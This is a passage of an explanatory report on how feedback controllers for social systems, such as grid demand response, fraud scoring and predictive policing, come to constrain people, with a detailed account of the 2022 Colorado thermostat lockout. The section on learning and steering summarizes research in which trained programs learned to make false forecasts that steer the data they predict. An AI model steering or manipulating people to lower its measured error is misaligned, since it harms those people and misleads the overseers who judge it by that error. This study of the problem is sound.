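# When stabilizing controllers for social systems end up controlling the people in them

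## What does it mean for a stabilizing system to control people?

A stabilizing controller measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a target. Engineers build such controllers into furnaces, aircraft and power plants. Governments and companies also build them for social systems, to hold down peak electricity demand, burglary, benefit fraud and the number of harmful posts on social media. Scholars of regulation call the versions that run on software "algorithmic regulation." Ulbricht and Yeung's (2021) paper of that name defines it as the sustained, intentional use of algorithmic decision-making to influence behavior or manage risk, and lists police work, fraud detection and online content among the areas where it occurs.

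Some of these controllers reach their target by reducing what people can do, including people nobody meant to restrict. Distinguishing this from ordinary regulation requires some terms, mostly from control engineering.

### The thermostat

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, by Pearson, works through the usual first example, a household furnace. It is 50°F outside, and the resident sets the thermostat to 65°F. A sensor measures the room's temperature. When the reading falls a little below 65°F, the thermostat opens the furnace's gas valve. When the reading rises a little above 65°F, the thermostat shuts the valve, the room cools, and the cycle repeats.

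The room temperature is the controlled quantity. The furnace is the actuator, the device through which the controller acts. Anything that pushes the temperature away from the target, such as wind or an open door, is a disturbance. Feedback is the loop in which the result of each action is measured and that measurement determines the next action. Engineers usually reserve the word "controller" for the component that computes the response, but for social systems it is more useful to apply it to the whole apparatus that measures and acts, which may be a combination of software, rules and staff.

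Feedback needs remarkably little information about causes, and the same chapter shows this with a car's cruise control. Suppose each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5. A driver who fixes the throttle at the right angle for 65 mph on a level road will slow to 60 on a 1% hill. Now let the throttle depend on the error, so that its angle is ten times the gap between the desired speed r and the actual speed y. For a grade of w percent, the two relations combine to give

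y = (100r − 5w) / 101

and the hill now costs about 0.05 mph instead of 5. (The car also settles slightly under 65 on level ground, which the designer can fix by setting r a little higher.) Nothing in the controller's rule identifies the hill. A headwind of the same force would produce the same correction. A feedback controller acts on the size of a deviation, whatever caused it, and this indifference is harmless as long as the causes are hills and weather.

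The quantity people care about can also differ from the one the sensor measures. A thermostat next to a roaring fireplace leaves the study cold. The textbook also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin plant who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the worker cooling the thermometer under a tap while the batch overheated. *Reflections on Cybernetics* borrows the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between the purpose *for* the user, which is a comfortable room, and the purpose *in* the device, which is only to eliminate a difference between two values. Similarly, a benefit agency may care about fraud, but its controller can only work on recorded fraud.

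### From a room to a population

In the thermostat example, the residents choose the target temperature and enjoy the warmth, but they also disturb the system. The lecture notes for University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* list the opening of doors and the number of people in the house among the disturbances. An engineer who cared only about the temperature record could improve it by locking the windows and limiting visitors. No one builds thermostats like that, partly because residents would remove them and partly because a thermostat can control only the furnace.

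Both protections weaken when the system controls a population instead of a room. Household electricity demand depends on when people cook, cool their homes or charge their cars, so their choices are the disturbance that the controller counteracts. The electricity is also meant to serve those same people. In social systems, the actuators act on people directly, through a higher price, a police patrol, a letter that stops a payment or the deletion of a post. The people who choose the target are often not the people the actuators act on.

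This way of describing government is established. *Regulation of and by algorithm in public services* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) describes regulatory control systems as having "directors" that set standards, "detectors" that gather information and "effectors" that modify behavior, whereas the effector in a home heating system heats air.

Control runs in both directions. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, observed that a thermostat switches the heating, but the room temperature, which the heating helps to produce, switches the thermostat, so which part is the controller depends on the point of view. Populations also act on the systems that control them, by complaining, voting, leaving or gaming the measurement. This matters for reform, but it doesn't much help a claimant whose payment has just stopped, because a population can take years to change a controller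 that affects each of its members within an hour.

### Buffering, influencing and constraining

A controller can deal with a disturbance by buffering it, by influencing people or by constraining them.

Buffering absorbs a disturbance without affecting anyone's choices. *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, uses the word only for passive damping, with an insulated wall, a car's shock absorbers and a reservoir as examples. For social systems a wider sense is more useful, one that also includes a battery that an operator charges and discharges, or spare staff who work through a surge of claims.

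A system influences people when it changes what they choose, through prices, requests or information, but leaves every option open. One example is the nudge, which *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2019) describes as a way of arranging choices that predictably alters behavior without forbidding anything. A system constrains people when it removes options or attaches penalties that make them unusable.

All three can appear on a hot evening. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), written for Colorado's legislators, explains that electricity supply and demand must match at every moment because a mismatch can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. Matching them is hardest from about 4 to 9 p.m., when solar output is falling and people are coming home and turning up the air conditioning. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts available and its customers are about to draw 1,050.

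The operator may discharge a battery to supply the missing 50 megawatts, and nobody at home notices. This has become routine. *California Grid Meets Highest Power Demand in Four Years Without Emergency Measures* (2026) reports that demand reached 50,335 megawatts on September 9, 2026, and that the state made no call for extra conservation. Bonner (2026), in *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave*, reported that home batteries sent more than 580 megawatts to the grid that evening. The grid operator's public request to save power is called a Flex Alert. Officials quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California hasn't issued a Flex Alert in nearly 4 years. Here's why* (2026) gave much of the credit to the 17,000 megawatts of batteries that the state had added in five years.

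Heatmap News' *The Texas Grid Has Had a Boring Summer Thanks to Batteries* (2026) reports a similar change in Texas. The state's grid operator issued six conservation appeals in one week of August 2023, but none in the summer of 2026 as of late August. Batteries there had just set a discharge record of about 13,256 megawatts, at 7:45 in the evening. Such buffers do run out, and an empty battery can't cover a shortfall. California's batteries need until about 3 p.m. to recharge.

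The utility may instead raise its prices between 4 and 9 p.m., so that enough people run the dryer or charge the car later. Or it may simply ask customers to use less power. In August 2025 Xcel Energy (2025), a Colorado utility, encouraged customers to set thermostats to 78 degrees or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., but anyone who preferred 72 could still choose it.

Finally, the utility may lock the thermostats at 78 degrees so that customers can't change them. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that this happened to 22,000 Colorado customers in 2022.

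Demand on the rest of the grid comes to 1,000 megawatts in all three versions of the evening, so the reading doesn't show how the operator got there. An operator judged only by that number gains nothing in measured performance by choosing the battery over the lock, and the lock may well be cheaper. Constraining people also simplifies the controller's task by reducing the range of disturbances it must be able to counteract. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, in the version given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, states this relationship precisely.

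The line between influencing and constraining people is not always sharp. A household that cannot afford the evening price has lost the option of a cool bedroom, like one with a locked thermostat, so the same tariff can influence one family and constrain the family next door. The distinction also depends on the override, a person's ability to undo the controller's action while it affects them. A utility that remotely raises a thermostat's setting has changed a default if the resident can lower it again, but has removed a choice if the resident cannot.

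### A test for the shift

Changing behavior cannot by itself be the mark of a stabilizing system gone wrong. Law enforcement openly aims to change behavior. A law against burglary removes an option on purpose, and a police force that stops burglars is working as declared. A usable test has to let that through and still catch the cases that ought to worry us:

*The shift from stabilizing a system to controlling people has occurred when the controller keeps the controlled quantity steady mainly by removing options from people who were not its declared target, or by removing more options than its declared purpose needs.*

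This report calls the two halves the bystander clause and the excess clause. Neither is enough alone. If police seal off a district for a month and burglary there drops to zero, the excess clause may not apply, because perhaps nothing milder would have brought it to zero. Yet almost everyone behind the cordon was never a burglar, so the bystander clause applies. Now suppose an agency correctly finds that a claimant hid one week's wages, and bars that claimant from benefits for life. The bystander clause does not apply, because the claimant was exactly the declared target, but the ban is excessive because recovering a week's money does not require it. Only the excess clause can apply where a rule declares everyone a target, as a platform's terms of service do for every user.

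The test says "mainly" because any controller that sorts people will produce false positives: people, places or posts that it wrongly flags as risky. One wrongly deleted post is an error and does not amount to a shift. Whether "mainly" applies depends on how far the controlled quantity would move if someone lifted the constraint but left the buffers and prices in place. Whether "needs" applies depends on how the constraint compares with the least restrictive method that would have reached the same target. Public health ethics has a similar principle. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, holds that a state pursuing proper health goals should minimize intrusion and coercion in people's private lives. Both comparisons are with things that did not happen, and the evidence is often thin, so many real cases will be matters of degree.

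The Council also ranked health policies on a ladder by how far they intrude. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes this ranking for assuming that people have the most autonomy when the state leaves them alone, and argues that an intervention can also enhance autonomy. The same objection applies here. A rolling blackout, for example, briefly takes away every use of electricity in a neighborhood, but utilities rotate such outages to prevent a larger failure that would take away far more. Lost options should therefore be measured against what people could have done that evening had the controller not acted, rather than against an evening with no power problems. The test identifies what is doing the stabilizing, but it doesn't settle whether a constraint was justified.

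### Scores, thresholds and staff

In a typical system of this kind, software gives each case a score, a threshold separates high scores from the rest, written rules determine what may follow from a high score, and staff decide what to do or carry out what the rules require. Few of these systems search for the best action and then carry it out themselves. Yeung separates automated decision-making from techniques that only guide a person's decision, but a hurried official who approves every recommendation turns guidance into automation, even if the software stays the same. Lowering the threshold usually catches more true cases but also produces more false positives.

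Many of these scores are predictions, and using them is a form of what Heylighen and Joslyn call feedforward, which means acting on a forecast before a deviation appears. Their example is a thermostat with an outdoor sensor. It registers the cold and starts the furnace early, but someone indoors has just switched on the oven, so the room overheats. No sensor can supply complete information about what is coming, so feedforward is bound to make mistakes, and only feedback, which corrects errors after they appear, keeps them from accumulating. Similarly, a benefit office's data may leave out the innocent explanation for something that looks suspicious. If the agency never learns which of its suspicions were wrong, its errors go uncorrected and accumulate.

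"Low variance" is also often meant loosely. Strictly, the variance of a set of readings is the average squared distance from their mean, so readings of 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. An agency that loses exactly 5% of its budget to fraud every year has a serious problem even though the variance of that percentage is zero. When officials speak of stability, they often mean fewer bad surprises, such as blackouts, scandals or crimes that make the news, and they may not have computed a variance at all. Bad surprises are also one-sided, whereas variance includes departures from the mean that nobody has to answer for, such as an unusually quiet evening.

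Four kinds of social system have this structure. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, defines demand response as changes in customers' normal electricity use in response to prices or incentive payments. Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can focus on those places or people. Fraud scoring ranks benefit claimants by estimated risk to help an agency choose whom to investigate. Content moderation uses software, written policies and human reviewers to find posts that break a platform's rules and to remove them or limit their reach. Safety filters on AI assistants are a newer, related system. They screen users' requests and the assistant's answers for dangerous material, and they score a person's question.

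## Why can the search for low variance end in limits on behavior?

A battery, a higher price and a locked thermostat can all keep electricity demand steady. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces, and restrictions such as the lock reduce the variety of those disturbances. Research on machine learning has found a related problem, in which an institution can lower its forecasting errors by making people easier to predict.

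### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law of requisite variety from a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wants the same letter every time. No letter appears twice in the same column, so R has to change its move whenever D does.

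Suppose the table has nine rows, one for each disturbance, and three columns, one for each response available to R. No letter appears twice in the same column, so R can get the same outcome in at most three rows, by using each column once. In a fourth row R must reuse a column, which produces a different outcome. With nine disturbances and three responses, there must therefore be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

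If variety is measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. With a term for buffering, the law takes the form given on Principia Cybernetica Web:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that matter, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and K is the variety that buffering absorbs. With base-2 logarithms, variety is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible states.

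On an invented street, three households own car chargers that draw 1, 2 and 4 kW. Each household may or may not plug in this evening, which makes eight patterns with eight different totals, from 0 to 7 kW, so V(D) is 3 bits. The operator has one generator, which is either off or supplying 4 kW, so V(R) is 1 bit. Without a buffer, the operator cannot reduce the street's draw on the main line to fewer than 2^(3 − 1) = 4 possible values. Running the generator whenever the total is 4 kW or more achieves that minimum, leaving a draw of 0, 1, 2 or 3 kW.

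The operator can get from four values down to one in several ways:

- **More responses.** A generator with eight settings, from 0 to 7 kW, can match every total. V(R) rises to 3 bits.
- **More buffering.** The old generator stays, and a battery automatically supplies up to 3 kW. Up to four different totals now look alike on the line, so K is 2 bits.
- **Fewer disturbances.** The operator forbids the households with the 1 kW and 2 kW chargers to charge in the evening. The only totals left are 0 and 4 kW, which the old generator can match. V(D) falls to 1 bit.

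The main line reads zero all evening in every version, but in the last one two families can no longer use their chargers. When the disturbances are people's choices, lowering their variance, V(D), means giving people fewer options.

Ashby illustrated the difference between buffering and responding with a tortoise, whose shell blunts every blow, and a fencer, who wears no armor and has to parry. In the formula, a battery belongs in K, like the shell, only if it works automatically. If an operator switches it on and off, it belongs in V(R).

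A good regulator also hides what it is regulating against. Ashby imagined choosing between two heated water baths by looking at a day's temperature records. The better bath's record shows no trace of the drafts and cold objects that disturbed it. This has no downside for a water bath, but a perfectly flat demand curve contains no information about what households wanted to do that evening, so an official who sees only the curve can't tell what they had to give up to flatten it.

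Ashby also pointed out that perfect regulation makes complete control possible. If a regulator can hold an outcome at one value despite any disturbance, whoever sets the target can choose the outcome. An operator who can keep a city's power use at 1,000 megawatts regardless of what its residents do may well be able to keep it at 900.

### How institutions reduce variety

Institutions usually face far more variety than they can match. A benefit office with 50 caseworkers may serve 100,000 claimants whose lives all differ. Ashby considered what can be done when the regulator is much smaller than the system it faces. One can accept a lower standard or enlarge the regulator. Otherwise, the only hope is that the disturbances vary less than they seem to, because some of them repeat or move together. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, meaning something the regulator discovers. A utility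 that learns how closely evening demand follows the afternoon temperature has discovered a constraint and will face fewer surprises.

An institution that fails to find a regularity can also impose one. If every household must stop charging at 5 p.m., demand after 5 becomes easier to handle without anyone having to learn anything about households. V(D) may fall by the same amount whether the regularity is found or imposed, and the inequality has no term for how the reduction was achieved.

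The British cybernetician Stafford Beer applied these ideas to institutions in *Designing Freedom*, a series of lectures from 1973. In Beer's account, institutions cut variety through hierarchy, through rules, or by "shooting the cat", which means removing the source of a disturbance. A hierarchy passes summaries upward, so the director of a benefit office sees a caseload rather than the individual people the caseworker saw. A rule treats different cases as the same. Only shooting the cat still looks alarming when an organization does it routinely, but the other two methods can restrict people just as much. For example, a rule that stops payment after one missed appointment treats a claimant in hospital the same as one who has vanished.

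Ashby's law does not make any of this necessary. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is a "limited tautology" and that treating it as an empirical truth can cause designers to miss options. Ashby had already conceded much of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He also called it trite in simple cases and thought its value lay in systems too complicated for intuition.

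Ashby argued that Hitler had only one man's power to regulate Germany, though he added that this remained to be tested. His argument assumes that the population's variety is fixed. But a dictator who frightens people into behaving alike lowers V(D), the variety of disturbances, and then needs few responses to deal with those that remain.

Principia Cybernetica Web explains that a controller does not, in general, need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, though the law is often quoted as saying so. That stronger version ignores K. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment with roughly two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Dewhurst's warning about missed options applies to an official who believes the stronger version and cannot hire more staff. The official will conclude that claimants must vary less, and may never consider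 a reserve fund that covers payments while slow cases are sorted out.

So restriction is one of the options available under the law, but the law gives no reason to prefer it. The preference comes from the burdens each option imposes and who bears them.

### Learning and steering

Forecasting can also lead to limits on behavior. Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about people often change what they forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this made published economic forecasts self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. When a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Researchers call such predictions performative.

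Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the error of a performative prediction into two parts. Let φ be the model an institution uses now and θ a model that might replace it. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error of θ on the data people produce while φ is in use. What the institution will experience after the switch is the error of θ on people who are reacting to θ, which is R(θ, θ). This is the performative risk, PR(θ). Adding R(φ, θ) and subtracting it again changes nothing, and gives

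PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Anyone with the existing records can estimate R(φ, θ) and look for a model that makes it small, which is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracket compares the same model's performance on the population before and after people react to the model. If the bracket is negative, the predictions improved because the people changed, which Hardt and colleagues call steering.

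Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B. On existing records, A has an average error of 1.0 and B has 1.5. People don't react to A, so its error stays at 1.0. They react to B, perhaps because it rewards those who stick to a routine, and its error in use falls to 0.5. The bracket for B is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. A team that trains on old records picks A, while a team that tests both models on live customers and keeps the more accurate one picks B, even though B was worse at describing people as they were. The second team can make this choice without intending to manipulate anyone, because the error it measured after deployment really is lower.

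Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, show which parts of the error an institution can reduce by acting on people. For a person with a given profile, the expected squared error is

(remaining noise) + (average shift in behavior + bias)² + (variance of the model)

Bias here is the average difference between people's behavior and the model's prediction. In Shmueli and Tafti's invented scenario, a platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores based on how often drivers use an app while driving. Suppose the model predicts six uses an hour for a group that actually averages four, so the bias is −2. The platform could remove the bias by improving the model, or by sending enough notifications to raise the drivers' average to six, a shift of +2. Making the drivers behave more alike would also reduce the noise. If the platform changed the drivers'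 behavior this way, the insurer would see accurate scores, but the roads would be more dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. They show that you can't tell from a measure of accuracy whether the platform improved the model or changed the drivers' behavior.

Whether software learns to steer what it predicts can depend on a detail of how engineers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a very small test in which a program had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average. Without steering, the best forecast was zero for both. But whenever the program forecast more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying on the next round. Such a forecast added about 0.25 to the squared error in that round but removed a source of error in the next.

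Programs trained in the ordinary way, one step at a time, did not use the opportunity. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to make the false forecast, although the measure of error was the same as before. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change interests to some degree, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real platform. But the results make it plausible that selecting programs by their later results is enough to produce this behavior, and a company does that when it keeps whichever model did best last quarter.

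Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this by rotating the programs among copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed in the simulated recommender. Penalties meant to limit the side effects of AI agents can create a related incentive, known as an interference incentive.

### When steering is welcome

Predictions are often meant to change what people do. When a collision alarm works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Similarly, public employment services use risk scores to predict who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and offer those people training. If the training helps, they find work sooner than predicted.

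Whether a system ends up limiting people's behavior depends on what it optimizes. An employment service judged by how many people find work has a reason to train those it expects to stay unemployed, even though their success would make its forecasts wrong. If it were judged by the accuracy of its forecasts, it would do better to leave them untrained.

Even welcome steering makes it harder for an institution to learn what people are like. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model trained on some of the people affected by its predictions will work for everyone else. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the model appears accurate until it is used on everyone. They applied their results to German labor market records from 1975 to 2017. As more job seekers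 were sent to training, the guarantee on the model's accuracy outside the sample became weaker. That guarantee is a worst-case bound, and actual errors may be much smaller.

A model can also settle at a point where the data it helps create keep confirming it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. Police records can work this way when officers find crime mainly where a forecast sent them. Routine checks against new data then show no error, even if a quite different model would have served people better.

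### Performative power

How much an institution can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this, performative power:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the current data describing person u, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. The average is over everyone who deals with the firm. The distance can be in any relevant unit, such as minutes of video watched or kilowatts used. An investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goal, and measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P.

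The measure P, the average distance a firm can shift people, limits how much the firm can gain by steering them. Once people react, the model that is best on existing records has an error at most 4LP higher than that of the best possible model, where L is the most the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. If L is 2 and P is 0.05, steering can lower the firm's error by no more than 0.4. If P is zero, the firm can't steer people, so it can lower its error only by learning. Economists make a similar distinction between sellers who must accept the market price and sellers big enough to set it.

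Hardt and colleagues then examined what raises and lowers P, using a simplified market in which people change their behavior to win a favorable decision. People in this market will spend no more effort on complying than the service is worth to them over the next best alternative, so good outside options lower P. Competition can lower it much further, and even two firms bring it to zero at equilibrium if they offer perfect substitutes. Tailoring decisions to each individual raises P because the firm can then push each person to their own limit.

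By this reasoning, many public bodies should have a great deal of performative power, because a household can't switch to another electricity grid and a claimant refused by the benefit agency has no second agency to try. The comparison is only suggestive, because people in the model know the decision rule and respond to it rationally, whereas claimants often don't know what lowers their score. Claimants may avoid anything that might look odd, or not apply at all.

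Measurements exist mainly for online platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They use a more cautious figure, along with assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, to estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a competitor's traffic. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which the feed algorithm on the social network X made users' political opinions more conservative, an effect that persisted after the algorithm was switched off.

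In these experiments, the platforms influenced users without constraining them, since users could still scroll down or look elsewhere. High performative power therefore doesn't prove that a system has begun to control people in the sense meant here. It does mean that the institution can benefit from changing people, and if it can also remove their options, doing so may be the most reliable way to change them.

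### A thousand households

A neighborhood of 1,000 households brings both mechanisms together. Suppose that each household's evening demand averages 3 kW, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 kW. For n households with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the total is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If the households vary independently, ρ is zero and the variance is 1,000. The standard deviation of the total is then about 32 kW, or 1% of the neighborhood's average demand of 3,000 kW. One family's late dinner offsets another's early night, and much of the variation cancels out without any action by the operator.

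On hot evenings, though, everyone turns on the air conditioning at the same time. A correlation of only 0.1 between households raises the variance to 1,000 + 99,900 = 100,900, and the standard deviation to about 318 kW. This tenfold increase in the standard deviation comes entirely from the correlation, since each household's own use is no more variable than before.

The operator wants to cut the deviation of total demand from 318 to 159 kW. Locking the thermostats within a band narrow enough to halve each household's deviations achieves this. It also halves the number of distinguishable levels of demand open to each household, a loss of one bit of variety per household, or 1,000 bits across the neighborhood. The typical error of a forecaster who always predicts the average also falls from 318 to 159 kW, with no improvement in the forecasting method.

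A battery that absorbs half of every deviation would do the same for the grid. It would need a capacity of roughly 318 kW to cope with all but about one evening in 20. Suppose, using invented prices, that the battery costs $100 per kilowatt per year, or $31,800, while the locks cost $1,800 a year to run and are used on 20 evenings. If the objective includes only the operator's own costs, it favors the locks because they are $30,000 a year cheaper. The same calculation works with other prices.

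The locks affect 1,000 households on 20 evenings a year, or 20,000 household-evenings. If the lost comfort costs each household $1.50 an evening ($30,000 / 20,000), it cancels the $30,000 advantage.

| Price on one household's lost comfort for one evening | Yearly cost of locks | Yearly cost of battery | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,800 | $31,800 | Locks |
| $1.00 | $21,800 | $31,800 | Locks |
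| $1.50 | $31,800 | $31,800 | Tie |
| $2.00 | $41,800 | $31,800 | Battery |

Leaving comfort out of the objective has the same effect as giving it zero weight. Operators can do this without noticing, because they pay for batteries but not for the discomfort of people in hot bedrooms.

The table leaves out some options. The problem came from correlation, and lowering it from 0.1 to about 0.024 would also reduce the standard deviation to 159 kW, without narrowing the range of any household's use. Prices that encourage people to cool their homes or charge their cars at different times might provide part of that reduction in correlation.

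The operator could also lock only the households that accept a payment, so someone whose illness makes heat dangerous could refuse. A single price of $1.50 is far too low for that person and too high for a family that is out all evening. Suppose the operator offers $1 an evening and half the households accept. If they are as variable as the rest, the standard deviation falls to about 238 kW, and a 159 kW battery can provide the rest of the reduction. The payments come to $10,000, the battery to $15,900 and the locks to at most $1,800. The total is at most $27,700, which is less than the full battery costs.

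## What happens when a utility can hold a household's thermostat?

Many utilities pay households to let them adjust an air conditioner, heat pump or car charger when the grid is short of power. Most of these programs, a form of demand response, let the household override the adjustment. One afternoon in August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy blocked such overrides for about 22,000 customers who had agreed to join its program.

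### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a power grid store no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. In large power plants, heavy rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which in North America completes 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the rotors' kinetic energy and they slow down. The grid's frequency then falls at a rate of about

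60 × ΔP / (2 × H × S) hertz per second

Here ΔP is the shortfall, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds the energy stored in their rotors could supply that capacity. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts of generators running, an H of 4 seconds and a sudden shortfall of 50 megawatts. Its frequency would fall by 0.375 hertz in the first second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 59.5 hertz in less than a second and a half. At about that frequency, automatic switches on many North American grids start disconnecting customers.

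Operators therefore keep reserves that respond within seconds. Demand response mostly deals with a slower problem, hot evenings when operators can see hours ahead that reserves will run low. If the reserves run out, the utility has to cut power to whole neighborhoods in turn. It could avoid this by building more plants, but O'Connor notes that plants built for peak demand stand idle most of the year. Xcel has projected a capacity shortage in Colorado and plans to cover part of it with demand response.

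### An event, step by step

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards program gives Colorado customers a $100 credit for enrolling a smart thermostat and $25 for each year they take part. An evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, included in Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), describes how the program worked in the summer of 2020. Xcel called 15 events between June and August, all on weekdays between 2 and 8 p.m. Each lasted four or six hours.

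A customer might keep the house at 74°F. Two hours before the event, the software lowers the setpoint to 72°F, which cools the walls and furniture as well as the air. This precooling uses extra electricity while there is still plenty. When the event starts, the setpoint rises to 78°F, and the compressor stays off until the house has warmed to that temperature. It then runs less than usual, because heat enters a house more slowly when the indoor temperature is closer to the outdoor one. An uncomfortable customer can override the event by changing the setting. When the event ends, the setpoint drops back to 74°F and the compressor has to remove the heat that has built up. This rebound moves part of the demand to later in the evening.

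Only 44% of Xcel customers surveyed after an event knew that one had taken place. Of those who knew, 44% had overridden it, or about 20% of everyone surveyed if the rest left their thermostats alone. Close to 90% expected to stay in the program, and only about 4% a year left. Discomfort is hard to measure in such surveys, since many customers also reported a change in comfort on a day when Xcel had called no event.

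### The Colorado lockout

On August 30, 2022, temperatures in the Denver area climbed into the 90s and a power plant in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. Xcel took control of thousands of customers' thermostats, and the customers could not override the settings. Tony Talarico told Denver7 that he tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F. According to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, the thermostat program was six years old and had 22,190 participants among Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers.

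Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lock, saying that customers choose to join and are paid for giving up some control. He conceded that the event was uncomfortable for a short time but said it helped everybody. Xcel's website warned that in rare emergencies customers could not override events. Under the program's terms for Minnesota, which Xcel gave to South Dakota's regulators in 2019, customers may leave a "Voluntary Event" at any time. Xcel may call a "Mandatory Event", which they cannot leave, only after an official alert that the utility can no longer meet its customers' expected needs. At the next level of alert, blackouts are imminent or have begun.

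Two pages advertising the program gave customers no reason to expect a lock. Google, offering Xcel's credits to owners of its Nest thermostats, told them "you will always remain in control." On an enrollment page that was online in August 2026, EnergyHub invites customers to "opt out of any event, any time." New customers also misunderstood ordinary events. In a small 2020 survey, more than half expected Xcel to adjust their thermostats by two or three degrees instead of four, and 40% expected an email beforehand, although Xcel no longer sent any.

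Some of the people who complained said they had never agreed to the program. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had not enrolled and had received no payments, but was locked out anyway. Nobody has confirmed his account, and Xcel said participants sign up voluntarily. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined an older Xcel program that switches air conditioners off and on, and she suspected that program was the cause.

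A similar complaint appeared in August 2026. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes a video in which a woman says her thermostat, at 79°F, warned that she was not allowed to lower it because the regional grid was under stress. She wanted opting out to be easier for households with infants or elderly people. The Daily Dot could not verify the video or her claims, so the article doesn't establish that Xcel locked thermostats a second time.

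### The case for the lock

A blackout stops the air conditioner altogether, along with the refrigerator, the lights, the elevator and any medical equipment without a battery. It also affects people who never enrolled in a program and receive no payment, because utilities cut power to whole circuits. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, cite research showing that home air conditioning has substantially reduced heat deaths in the United States.

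Their study also lets us estimate how much power the Colorado event saved. Households in a San Diego program saved between 0.25 and 0.43 kilowatts each during a heat wave the following week. If the 22,000 Xcel customers saved 0.4 kilowatts each, the event freed about 9 megawatts. Assuming a home draws 3 kilowatts on a hot evening, a blackout would have had to cut off roughly 3,000 homes to free the same amount. Making 22,000 paid volunteers somewhat too warm seems clearly better than that, if a blackout was a real possibility.

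The lock itself added only the savings that overrides would have undone. If a fifth of customers would have overridden the event, as in 2020, it added roughly 2 megawatts, the demand of six or seven hundred homes. That estimate may be too low for an emergency, because the hottest evenings give every household the same reason to override at the same time. An operator also can't know in advance how many will.

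South Dakota's regulators asked Xcel whether all customers could opt out of an event at once. In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), the company replied that the regional grid operator could require mandatory events, which customers could not opt out of. The regulators also asked why a customer who can opt out should receive a rebate at all. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and might change the terms for customers who abused them. Both questions are reasonable, since other customers help to pay for the rebates, but they push the utility toward restricting overrides, as will a planner who wants to count thermostats as a substitute for a power plant.

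The lockout looks mostly acceptable under the bystander clause because the enrolled customers were its declared target. Talarico's case is harder to accept, since he was in his partner's house and one person's enrollment binds everyone who lives there. Under the Minnesota terms, customers are even asked to try to restrict other people's access to the thermostat. Whether the excess clause applies depends on whether a milder measure would have kept those 2 megawatts. Events that began in California the next day provide some evidence that one might have.

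### What a phone alert did in California

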